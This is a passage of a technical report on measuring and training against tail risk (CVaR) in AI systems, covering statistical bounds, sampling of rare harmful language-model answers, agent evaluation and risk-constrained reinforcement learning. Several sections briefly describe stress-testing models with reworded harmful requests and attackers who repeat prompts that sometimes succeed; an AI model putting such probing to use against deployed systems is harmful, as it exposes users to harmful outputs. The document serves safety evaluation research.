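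Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) prove that their lower bound is always tighter than Brown's (2007), and their upper bound was usually much tighter in experiments. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still called these bounds the state of the art. The 2019 paper misprints its integral for CVaR, which *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects.

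If losses have no known maximum, the evaluator has to assume something else about the tail. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) keeps the usual estimate for light-tailed losses. For heavy tails, it cuts off the largest observations and requires a bounded moment, such as a limit on the average squared loss. Without such an assumption, the evaluator can't put a finite upper bound on CVaR, because an arbitrarily large loss could be too rare to have appeared in the runs.

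### Extrapolating past the worst run

An evaluator who wants CVaR at α = 0.999 from 1,000 runs has one run in the tail. Extreme value theory offers a way to use the moderately bad runs instead. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, describe the standard procedure, called peaks over threshold. The evaluator picks a threshold u, records how far each larger loss exceeds it, and fits a scale σ and a shape ξ to those excesses. Then

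$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{r^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1-F(u)}{1-\alpha}$$

Here r is the share of losses above u divided by the tail share of interest. When ξ is zero, the excesses are exponential and the formula becomes u + σ(1 + ln r). For Pareto losses, ξ is 1 divided by the tail index.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 runs lose more than 2, and the fitted scale is 1. The answer then depends on the shape:

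| Shape ξ | CVaR at 0.99 | CVaR at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 40 |

One hundred excesses give only a rough estimate of the shape parameter ξ. The standard error of the usual maximum likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses, so an estimate of 0.25 from 100 excesses has a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.5. With the scale held fixed, the CVaR at 0.999 ranges from 7.6 to 40 across that interval. The extrapolation is still more informative than the single worst run, but the evaluator should publish the CVaR range with it.

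Raising the threshold makes the generalised Pareto approximation more likely to hold but leaves fewer excesses to fit. Davar and colleagues choose the threshold automatically with a series of goodness-of-fit tests and fall back on the ordinary average when no threshold fits. They also keep the shape parameter away from 1, where the estimated CVaR grows without bound.

The method suits storms and market losses better than some failures of AI systems, because it assumes that catastrophes are larger versions of the bad outcomes already seen. An evaluator may learn something about very rude answers from mildly rude ones, but can't use them to predict whether an agent will delete a database for an unrelated reason.

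### Prompts, answers and whole runs

These formulas don't define a "run". An evaluator of a language model might use "the worst runs" to mean the worst prompts, the worst of many answers to the same prompt, or the worst complete runs of an agent that takes many steps.

Suppose one model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, while another fails 1% of the time on every prompt. A test with one answer per prompt gives both a failure rate of 1%, and so the same CVaR at every level. If the evaluator instead averages many answers to each prompt before computing CVaR, the worst 1% of prompts have an average loss of 1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. Someone who can check an answer and ask again would much prefer the second model. But if 100 people send the second model the same prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a bad answer.

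Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that people find easy. They wrote 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four was enough. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

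Part of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong. But the perfect score with retries means the best models' remaining errors come from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. For a user who needs every answer to be right, the relevant figure is 85.8%.

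The same arithmetic applies to the steps of an agent. If each of 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, about 10% of complete runs contain at least one error. The harm an error causes depends on whether the agent notices it and recovers, which an evaluator can learn only by following the run to its end.

### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied repeated answers to the same harmful request. They tested five small open models on 313 requests that used no tricks to get around safety training. For each request, they compared the model's single most predictable response with 10,000 random ones.

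| Model | Harmful in one response | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Running each prompt only once would miss most of these failures, though they would happen in use. If a million people a day each send one request with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there will be one harmful answer a day on average.

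Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. On average, the weighted share of harmful answers equals the original model's true rate. For example, if 200 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful and each has a weight of 0.00025, the estimated rate is 200 × 0.00025/500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original model would probably have produced no harmful answers.

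The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison is weak for harmful answers rarer than about one in 10,000, because the ordinary sample contains one or none. The method needs an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. If the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered model almost never gives, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. The evaluator also needs access to the model's weights, which most outside testers of commercial systems don't have.

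Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer, not its severity. The grader scored answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted any score of 0.75 or higher as harmful, so a CVaR calculated from the result would provide no more information than the failure rate. Importance sampling can estimate severity too. *Computation of VaR and CVaR using stochastic approximations and unconstrained importance sampling* (2008) uses one altered distribution for VaR and another for CVaR. The best distribution for VaR depends only on whether a loss passes the threshold, while the best one for CVaR also favours outcomes in proportion to how far they pass it. A loss that exceeds VaR by 10 therefore gets ten times the boost of one that exceeds it by 1. Nobody can construct that distribution exactly without already knowing the tail, and Davar and colleagues point out that in complex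 systems it may not even be clear which changes make extreme outcomes more common.

### Restarting an agent where the uncertainty is

When an agent is run from start to finish, most of the model calls go to steps that have little to do with the worst outcomes. Suppose an agent takes two steps. In 1% of runs, a tool returns a wrong value at the first step, and the agent then does serious damage half the time. Otherwise the second step is harmless. One thousand complete runs use 2,000 model calls, but only about ten of them show what the agent does after a wrong value.

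An evaluator who can restart the agent from a chosen point can divide the 2,000 calls differently. The best split uses about 1,817 calls on the first step, to estimate how often the tool goes wrong, and 183 on the step after a wrong value. The standard error of the estimated rate of damage falls from 45% of the true rate to 24%, because no calls are used on the harmless second step, which took 990 calls in the complete runs.

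This split requires knowing in advance which steps matter. Tail-Influence Sampling, which Bourigault and colleagues developed in the same paper as the result on rare failures, identifies them from a trial sample called the pilot. The evaluator queries every state of the workflow equally often, builds a provisional model of what tends to follow each state, and uses it to calculate the distribution of total losses and its VaR. The evaluator then calculates how far each outcome in the pilot would move the final CVaR estimate. The standard deviation of these effects for a given state is the state's influence, σ. A state has zero influence if its outcomes are fully predictable, or if they vary but can never push a run into the tail.

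If state g receives n queries, the error variance of the final estimate is approximately

$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when each state's share of the queries is proportional to its influence, a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. With influences of 1 and 3 and 100 queries, an even split gives a variance of 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20, and a split of 25 and 75 gives 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16. If only one of ten states has any influence, the ideal split gives a tenth of the variance of equal sampling. The evaluator reserves a small share of the queries for equal sampling in case the pilot was wrong, draws fresh queries, and discards the pilot data.

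Bourigault and colleagues tested the method on CliffWalking, a standard problem in which a walker crosses a grid beside a cliff and slips sideways on two moves out of three. They estimated CVaR at α = 0.9 with 400 queries for each of 149 combinations of position and move. The mean squared error was 18% lower than with an allocation designed for the mean, 41% lower than when they allocated queries by how often the walker visited each position, and 76% lower than with complete runs using the same number of queries. With only 50 queries per combination, however, the tail-based method had no clear advantage over the mean-based one. Complete runs needed two to three times as many queries to match the tail-based method's accuracy.

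At the largest budget, the method beat both visit-based allocation and complete runs in all 18 versions of an inventory problem with random supply disruptions.

### When the pilot misses the bad outcome

The method can also do much worse than equal sampling, which spreads queries evenly. The table gives its mean squared error at 400 queries per state, as a multiple of the error from equal sampling. The combined version averages the influence-based shares with visit-based ones.

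| Test | Influence only | Combined | Visits only | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states, only one matters | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| Ten states, all matter equally | 4.30 | 1.52 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
| CliffWalking | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| MMLU-Pro, Granite 4.2 8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B | 1.38 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro, GLM-4 32B | 1.77 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

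When all ten states matter equally and each has a 1% chance of a bad outcome, equal sampling is already ideal. The pilot draws 101 outcomes per state, so it has a 36% chance of missing the bad outcome in any given state. A state whose bad outcome is missed appears harmless and gets hardly any further queries. With a smaller budget of 100 queries per state, the pilot misses the bad outcome in a given state 67% of the time, and the error is 5.4 times that of equal sampling.

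The MMLU-Pro tests had language models answer each of 50 exam questions and then review their own answer, for six calls in all. The prompt for each review contained only the question, the latest answer, the model's stated confidence and an instruction, so each question had 91 possible prompts, and the evaluator could query any of them directly. Influence-based sampling was worse than equal sampling for two of the six models and worse than visit-based sampling for all six. More queries did not reliably help. For GLM-4, influence-based sampling's error rose from 1.02 times that of equal sampling at 50 queries per prompt to 1.77 times at 400.

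Because of these failures, Bourigault and colleagues combined the two methods. Every state gets at least half the share that either method would give it, so the error variance is at most twice that of the better method. On MMLU-Pro, the combined version's error was 6% to 9% of equal sampling's for all six models, and it was the lowest of the practical methods for five of them.

The combined version was fixed before results were collected on 50 new FinQA questions, where the models chose among eight candidate answers and reviewed the choice twice. With 100 to 200 queries per prompt, its error was 9% to 10% of the error from equal sampling for Qwen3 4B, and 22% to 33% for Phi-4-mini. At 400 and 800 queries, it also had a lower error than visit-based sampling and complete runs for Phi-4-mini, but both remained better for Qwen3. Another method, which combined visits with influence on the mean,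 had a lower error than the combined version in all 16 comparisons, 15 of them statistically clear. The rare-failure result predicts this, and influence on the mean is also easier to learn.

An evaluator can choose between the two kinds of influence by comparing the shares they give in the pilot. Bourigault and colleagues propose using tail influence only when the shares differ by at least 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule picked the better method, or one not clearly worse, in 141 of 148 cases.

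The tests still make the approach look better than it is in one respect. Their prompts left out the conversation history, so the same few states kept recurring and one query could inform several steps. Most of the gain on CliffWalking came from this reuse. But an agent that has been writing software for hours is in a state that will never recur exactly. An evaluator could save the state and restart from it, but would first have to decide which states are similar enough to share data.

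### Inputs that nobody sampled

Small changes to a prompt can matter more than any statistical consideration. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it was below one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. Even an extremely precise measurement of the original wording would have given a poor idea of the risk.

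They then asked how well one set of requests predicts the worst cases in another. If a share q of requests has a harm probability above some limit, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the limit is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1% and 1,000 requests, that is 63%. They estimated q from 30% of the reworded requests, and the formula predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request would usually have ended up in both sets, which makes prediction much easier than it would be for future requests from new users.

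More runs can't make up for prompts that the test leaves out. They narrow the confidence interval around the CVaR of the test distribution, even if the test is unlike actual use. An evaluator has to look for kinds of harm the test misses by other means, such as incident reports and tests written by people who know how the system will be used.

Attackers invalidate the calculation more directly, because they choose their prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 produces a loss of 1 and the rest produce none. CVaR at 0.95 is then 0.02. An attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time and cause an average loss of 1, which is the worst case. If the prompt works only 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 500 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

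When the threat is an attacker, an evaluator should search for the worst input instead of sampling typical ones. If the search finds no failure, a better attacker might still find one, so the evaluator should report how much effort went into the search. The evaluator should also keep the prompts found this way out of the sample used to estimate CVaR. Their share of the combined set would depend on how long the testers searched, so the worst 5% of that set would not correspond to the worst 5% of outcomes in actual use.

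## Training systems on their worst outcomes

So far, this report has treated the mean and CVaR as ways to measure a fixed system. In training, the developer adjusts the system after each batch of runs to lower one of these measures, so the choice between them affects what the system does as well as how it ranks.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward or a cost for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that went well. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Developers train language models in the same way by scoring their answers, and each answer counts as a run.

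### Minimising the tail or limiting it

A developer who minimises either the mean loss or its CVaR has to combine usefulness and harm into one number, which means deciding how much task reward makes up for a unit of harm. The developer can instead measure harm separately and train the program to maximise its mean reward while keeping the CVaR of the harm under a limit.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a small maze. A short route to the goal earns more reward but passes a spot where a guard sometimes stands. Passing that spot incurs a cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with it. A longer route always incurs a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5, and the tail is the worst 5% of runs.

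| Route | Mean cost, guard there 15% of the time | Mean cost, guard there 10% of the time | CVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.7 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a limit of 5 on the mean, both routes qualify and the program should take the short one. With the same limit on CVaR, only the long route qualifies. If the guard is there 15% of the time, a developer could also get the long route by lowering the limit on the mean to 4.5. If the guard is there 10% of the time, no limit on the mean works, because any limit low enough to exclude the short route also excludes the long one. A program that only minimised the CVaR of the cost would take neither route.

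The usual way to enforce a limit d is to charge the program a price λ for each unit of CVaR and to adjust the price as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - d)\bigr)$$

The penalty weight rises while the program exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below the limit, and η sets how fast the weight changes. An existing method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, adjusts the weight using a learned estimate of CVaR. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) object that if this estimate is too low early in training, the weight will be too low, so they use the CVaR of recent episodes instead. This ties the weight to observed outcomes, although at α = 0.95 a window of 100 episodes has only five in its tail.

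### Most runs carry no training signal

Suppose the program's settings are θ and it gives the actions in a run the probability π. To lower the mean loss, training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi\bigr]$$

so every run counts in proportion to its loss. For CVaR, the minimisation formula gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(L-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha,\,0)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi\bigr]$$

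Changes in the threshold add no term to the gradient because the formula is flat at its minimum. A run that loses no more than VaR has a weight of zero. In the 20 runs at α = 0.9, the run that lost 12 has a weight of 100, the run that lost 5 has a weight of 30, and the other 18 have a weight of zero. At α = 0.95, if a developer samples 64 answers, only about three affect the training update.

The training signal can also vanish. In a pass/fail task at α = 0.95, a system early in training that improves from failing 90% of the time to failing 50% still has a CVaR of 1, because the worst 5% of its outcomes are all failures. The improvement therefore isn't rewarded, and training can stall. Once the failure rate falls below 5%, CVaR is a fixed multiple of the mean, so training on it has the same effect as ordinary training.

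*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) addresses the stall by training on the average over all runs at first, then gradually narrowing to the worst ones. It also makes bad runs more common by choosing harder conditions, such as a maze where the guard is usually present. This requires a setting that the developer can adjust to make bad runs more likely, and a language model has no obvious one.

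Another remedy is to learn the whole distribution of future costs from every run and calculate the tail average from that, as McCarthy's and Keswani's methods do. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the learned quantile curve has a root mean square error of δ, the CVaR is off by at most δ/√(1 − α), or about 4.5δ at α = 0.95. This approach makes better use of the data, but the same error in the curve can cause a larger error in the CVaR when the tail is narrower.

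In the maze, McCarthy and colleagues trained each method ten times. The program with a mean limit always took the short route. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic found the long route in 60% of attempts when the guard was there 15% of the time and in 30% when it was there 10% of the time. The failed attempts took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think the program overestimated the cost of the long route and explored too cautiously to correct the estimate. Their own method explores as if rewards were at the high end of its estimates and costs at the low end, while still judging costs by their tail. It found the long route in 100% of attempts at the higher guard frequency and 80% at the lower. However, it is less cautious during training, and they say it does not guarantee safe exploration.

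### Finding the bad answers that a model rarely gives

For language models, the shortage of bad outcomes to learn from gets worse as training succeeds. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it during training. A one-in-a-million answer will hardly ever come up in training, but it will come up when the model is in use.

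To address this, Zhao and colleagues train a second model alongside the main one to produce bad answers that the main model is still fairly likely to give. The main model's training then lowers the probability of those answers while continuing to raise the average reward. In a toy test, a small model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary training reduced that probability quickly but then made little further progress, while their method kept lowering it with nearly the same average reward.

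They also tried the method on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, using a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. It gave a better trade-off between average return and the share of very bad answers, although for the smaller model only where that share was already low. The method also trains a second model to be harmful, which used half the sampling budget, so the main model got half as many updates as in ordinary training. This mattered little here because training had nearly converged. In settings where it had not, the method did much worse than ordinary training with twice the updates. The harmful model is also a security risk, since it could do damage if someone stole it.

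### The tail of a run and the tail at each step

Most tasks take many steps, and a developer can apply CVaR either to the total loss of the run or at every step. The two methods can give very different values. Suppose a run consists of two fair coin flips, the loss is 1 if both go badly and 0 otherwise, and the tail share is 50%. CVaR is then 0.5 when applied to the total loss and 1 when applied at every step.

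The loss of 1 has a probability of 25%, so it fills half of the worst 50% of runs, and the whole-run CVaR is 0.5. The step-by-step CVaR is calculated backward from the last flip. After a bad first flip, the worst half of outcomes is a loss of 1, so the value is 1. After a good first flip, the value is 0. These two values are equally likely before the first flip, so the worst half is again 1, and the step-by-step CVaR equals the worst possible loss even with a tail share of one half.

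In the adversary form of CVaR, applying the measure at each step allows more pessimism than applying it once to the whole run. At α = 0.5, an adversary limited over the whole run may make any sequence of events at most twice as likely. An adversary limited at each step may double the probability of a bad result on every coin flip, which raises the probability of two bad flips from 1/4 to 1. At α = 0.95, a three-step sequence can become up to 20³ = 8,000 times as likely when the limit applies at each step.

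Despite this drawback, applying CVaR at each step has the advantage of time consistency. A criterion is time-consistent if, whenever it ranks one plan above another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, it also ranks that plan at least as high as the other today. Whole-run CVaR is not time-consistent, which is why the dispatcher paid to change the robot's route and then paid to change it back. With CVaR at each step, the sure route has a value of 4 and the risky route 6, both before and after the coin toss, so the dispatcher has no reason to switch. However, the values before the toss ignore the even chance that the robot stays in.

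Minimising whole-run CVaR also requires a policy that remembers past losses, because the best choice can depend on them. In the reserve reading of the minimisation formula, only losses beyond the reserve count. Suppose the reserve is 10 and one choice remains, between losing 3 for certain and an even chance of losing 0 or 5. A program that has lost 7 so far still has 3 in reserve. The sure loss fits within it, while the gamble overshoots by 1 on average, so the program takes the sure loss. A program that has already lost 10 overshoots by 3 with the sure loss and by 2.5 on average with the gamble, so it gambles. Once a program is in its tail, it is no more averse to risk than one that minimises average loss, which is a drawback for a robot that has just had an accident.

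Step-by-step CVaR needs only the current state. However, its value is harder to interpret because it is no longer the average over any fixed share of runs. It also ignores how good and bad luck even out over a long task.

### Learning step by step, and the worst path

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study a program that minimises step-by-step CVaR without knowing the probabilities in advance. In terms of losses, the best value V at step h in state s is

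$$V_h(s) = \min_a \bigl\{\, \ell(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(V_{h+1}(s')\bigr) \,\bigr\}$$

where ℓ is the immediate loss from action a and s′ is the random next state. Their algorithm fills in this equation from experience and treats actions it has rarely tried as better than they look, so that it tries them. They prove that its total shortfall against the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of attempts, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks toward zero. The bound also contains a factor that can become very large when a dangerous state is hard to reach, and they show that no algorithm can avoid this in general. A program can't learn to handle a situation that it almost never sees.

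Their test problem has a choice similar to the one between the steady and uneven systems. In terms of losses, one kind of action is a gamble that loses either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The steady action loses 0.6, except for a 0.1% chance of losing 1. At α = 0.95, the CVaR of a single step is 1 for the gamble and 0.61 for the steady action, so the program should choose the steady one. Over the four steps that matter in the basic version, this raises the mean loss from 2.0 to 2.4. Using whole-run CVaR would lead to the same choice, because all four gambles go badly in 6.25% of runs, more than the worst 5% that CVaR averages.

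Over 400 steps the two versions part company:

| Action repeated 400 times | Mean loss | Whole-run CVaR at 0.95 | Step-by-step value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even gamble | 200 | about 221 | 400 |
| Steady | 240 | about 241 | 243 |

The gamble now has the lower average loss even in the worst 5% of runs, but the step-by-step version still treats every flip as lost. That makes sense if a single bad step can be fatal, but it is too cautious if the losses merely add up. Du and colleagues recommend the step-by-step version where a catastrophe is possible and the whole-run version for settings such as finance, where a bad outcome means a larger loss but not a fatal one.

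Du and colleagues illustrate the difference between the whole-run and step-by-step versions with two medical treatments, but their example contains an error. Death counts as a loss of 1 and partial recovery as 0.4 or 0.5. The first treatment has a whole-run CVaR of 0.43, and they calculate 0.501 for the second, which would mean the two versions rank the treatments differently. But partial recoveries under the second treatment have a total probability of only 1.98%, so full cures make up most of its worst 5% of outcomes, and the correct figure is 0.2. The second treatment is therefore better under both versions. The example still shows how severe the step-by-step version can be, since that version gives the first treatment a value of 1, the same as certain death, when the chance of death is 0.25%.

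As α approaches 1, the value of each action depends only on the worst state that could follow it. Du and colleagues call this limit worst path learning. Probabilities no longer matter, so the program only has to learn which events are possible. If it hasn't yet encountered an event, it may overestimate an action's value but never underestimate it, so it keeps choosing that action until the bad event occurs and corrects the estimate. The total shortfall therefore stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts. The bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest event, so it is too large to be reassuring when a failure has a one-in-a-million chance. Once the program has encountered that failure, it treats the action the same as one that fails half the time.

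Engineers can also use whole-run CVaR to decide where a system may safely start. In *Risk-Sensitive Safety Analysis Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021) define a safe set as the starting states from which some policy keeps the CVaR of the worst violation during the run below a limit. For a stormwater tank, the violation might be how far the water rises above the permitted level. A safe set based on probability alone would treat an overflow of a centimetre like one of a metre. The exact problem is hard to solve because it depends on the run's history, so they calculate an upper bound on CVaR instead. The resulting set can leave out some safe states but doesn't include unsafe ones, provided the model of the system is right.

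### How much reward a tail limit costs

McCarthy and colleagues also ran two simulated navigation tasks in which each collision or similar mistake counted as 1 toward a limit of 10 per episode. They trained each method ten times, for 5 million steps each time, and tested it on 100 episodes after each run. The table compares their method with a program that has a limit on the mean.

| Task | Limit applies to | Reward | Mean cost | Average cost, worst 25% |
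|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | Mean | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| Reach a goal | Worst 50% | 34.2 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Reach a goal | Worst 25% | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| Press a button | Mean | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| Press a button | Worst 50% | 13.9 | 5.4 | 13.2 |
| Press a button | Worst 25% | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

The program with the stricter tail limit earned 7% less reward than the program with the mean limit in the first task and 23% less in the second. Part of that gap arose because the program with the mean limit broke its limit in both tasks. Comparing the two tail limits is fairer. Narrowing the tail from 50% to 25% reduced the reward by 4% in the first task and 19% in the second, and both drops are about the same size as the variation between training attempts.

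It is less clear that the tail limit affected the tail in particular. Under the mean limit, the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes was about twice the overall average. Under the stricter tail limit it was about 2.6 times the overall average, because the mean fell proportionally more than the tail did. A third task, heating and cooling a building through power cuts, suggests the same. Limiting the worst 5% of episodes lowered the mean cost by 143 and the tail average by 158, so costs fell by similar amounts across nearly the whole distribution. The penalty for electricity use more than doubled, from 606 to 1,299. The study doesn't include the natural control, a program with a stricter limit on the mean, set so that its reward matched.

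The method of Keswani and colleagues had the lowest average cost in seven of ten tasks with a cost limit of 25, including one tie. Their results table gives average costs, not tail costs, so it can't settle the question either. The effect on reward varied widely. In a task where a simulated ant has to run without speeding, their method had both the highest reward and the lowest cost. In a task where a robot has to circle within bounds, their method earned a reward of 46.7 at a cost of 19.2, while an ordinary method that limits the mean cost earned 69.6 at a cost of 4.0. The programs also differed in other ways, so these gaps are not due to CVaR alone.

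### A language model with an adjustable tail

A developer who trains on CVaR has to choose the tail share in advance, and changing it normally means retraining. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the tail share an input, so whoever runs the model can change it without retraining. For each training prompt, they draw a tail share at random, sample several answers, and train the model to lower the CVaR of those answers at that share. A small network turns the tail share into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model, which add about 1% to its size.

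The method computes CVaR separately for each prompt, with that prompt's worst answers as the tail, and then averages the results over all prompts. A prompt that always gets a bad answer therefore has no more weight than any other, unlike in SHARP, where the worst prompts make up the tail.

The main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The table gives losses on two of the three tasks: writing positive film reviews and continuing text without toxicity. The first three trained models use an earlier method with a fixed tail share. The adjustable model was set to the tail shares in the columns, none of which it had seen in training.

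| Model | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| Trained on worst 10% | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| Trained on worst 50% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.174 | 0.083 |
| Trained on worst 90% | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Adjustable | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.083 |

On film reviews, there seems to be a trade-off. Training on the worst 10% of outcomes instead of the worst 90% halves the loss in the tail but nearly doubles it over the broader 80%. Training on close to the average outcome even left the tail worse than in the untrained model.

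The size of the trade-off is doubtful, though. If the worst 20% of answers lose 0.71 on average and no answer can lose less than 0, the worst 80% must lose at least 0.2 × 0.71/0.8 = 0.18 on average, but the table lists 0.11. The two figures can't both be exact for the same model. If 0.71 is right, training on the tail worsened the broader average by at most 0.03 instead of 0.10. The scores also varied by about 0.25 between training attempts.

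On toxicity, and on a third task that scored harmful answers, the model trained on the worst 10% did better than the one trained on the worst 90% at every level reported, including the worst 80%. These results show no trade-off, and adjusting the level adds little because a model fixed at 10% does almost as well at every level. The main table doesn't include a model trained on the plain mean, so it doesn't show how one would compare.

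The adjustable model performed nearly as well as separate models trained for each level of caution. Prompting a model without this training to follow a given level worked much worse. Liu and colleagues say they have no rule for choosing the level, and warn that a user could turn the caution down. They recommend that high-stakes services restrict the range and log the choices.

### Limiting how often harm occurs

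A developer can limit the probability of a bad outcome instead of the tail average. Teaching a language model a new task can undo its safety training, and Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use this kind of limit in *Beyond Average Safety* to address the problem. They measure how much the model's log probability drops for each of 5,000 examples of safe answers, and allow at most 5% of the examples to drop by more than 0.1.

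This is a limit on VaR at 0.95, so on paper it ignores how much worse the worst examples get. A count of examples also can't guide training, since it doesn't change when the model changes slightly. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a stricter condition that does. If Δ is the amount by which an example gets worse, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(1+10\,(\Delta-0.1),\,0\bigr)\bigr] \le 0.05$$

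The expression inside the maximum simplifies to 10Δ, so under this condition the average worsening, with improvements counted as zero, is at most 0.005. With a reserve of zero, the minimisation formula then shows that CVaR at 0.95 is at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. The program was meant to limit how often harm occurs, but by limiting the average worsening it also limits the tail average. Severity therefore matters too, since a worsening of 25 on just one of the 5,000 examples would bring the average to its limit.

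To test the method, the researchers trained three models on 1,000 examples, half harmful and half useful. The table shows the results when the useful half was school mathematics. Harmful responses are measured as the share of 700 harmful prompts whose answers an automatic classifier flagged.

| Model | Measure | Before | Ordinary training | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Harmful responses | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
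| | Maths accuracy | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Harmful responses | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| | Maths accuracy | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful responses | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% |
| | Maths accuracy | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The limit kept harmful responses close to their starting level, which was already very high for Llama. It also removed most of the smallest model's gain in mathematics. The same model lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on an easier task, sorting film reviews by sentiment.

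For the 9B model, the share of harmful responses hardly changed, but the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability rose from 0.78 to 0.86. A limit on the likelihood of stored safe answers only indirectly controls what a model writes in response to a harmful request. The comparison also lacks a version that limits the plain average, so it doesn't show how much focusing on the tail contributed.

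### Calibration outside the tail

Verma and colleagues (2024) object that training on CVaR improves calibration in the tail but worsens it in other cases. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 10% of requests to a chatbot are dangerous, and a filter that can't tell them apart gives every request the same probability p of being dangerous. Its loss is −ln p on a dangerous request and −ln(1 − p) on a harmless one. The mean loss is lowest at p = 0.1, the true rate. At α = 0.8, as long as p is below one half, the worst 20% of cases consists of all the dangerous requests and an equal number of harmless ones, so

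$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.8} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(-\ln p - \ln(1-p)\bigr)$$

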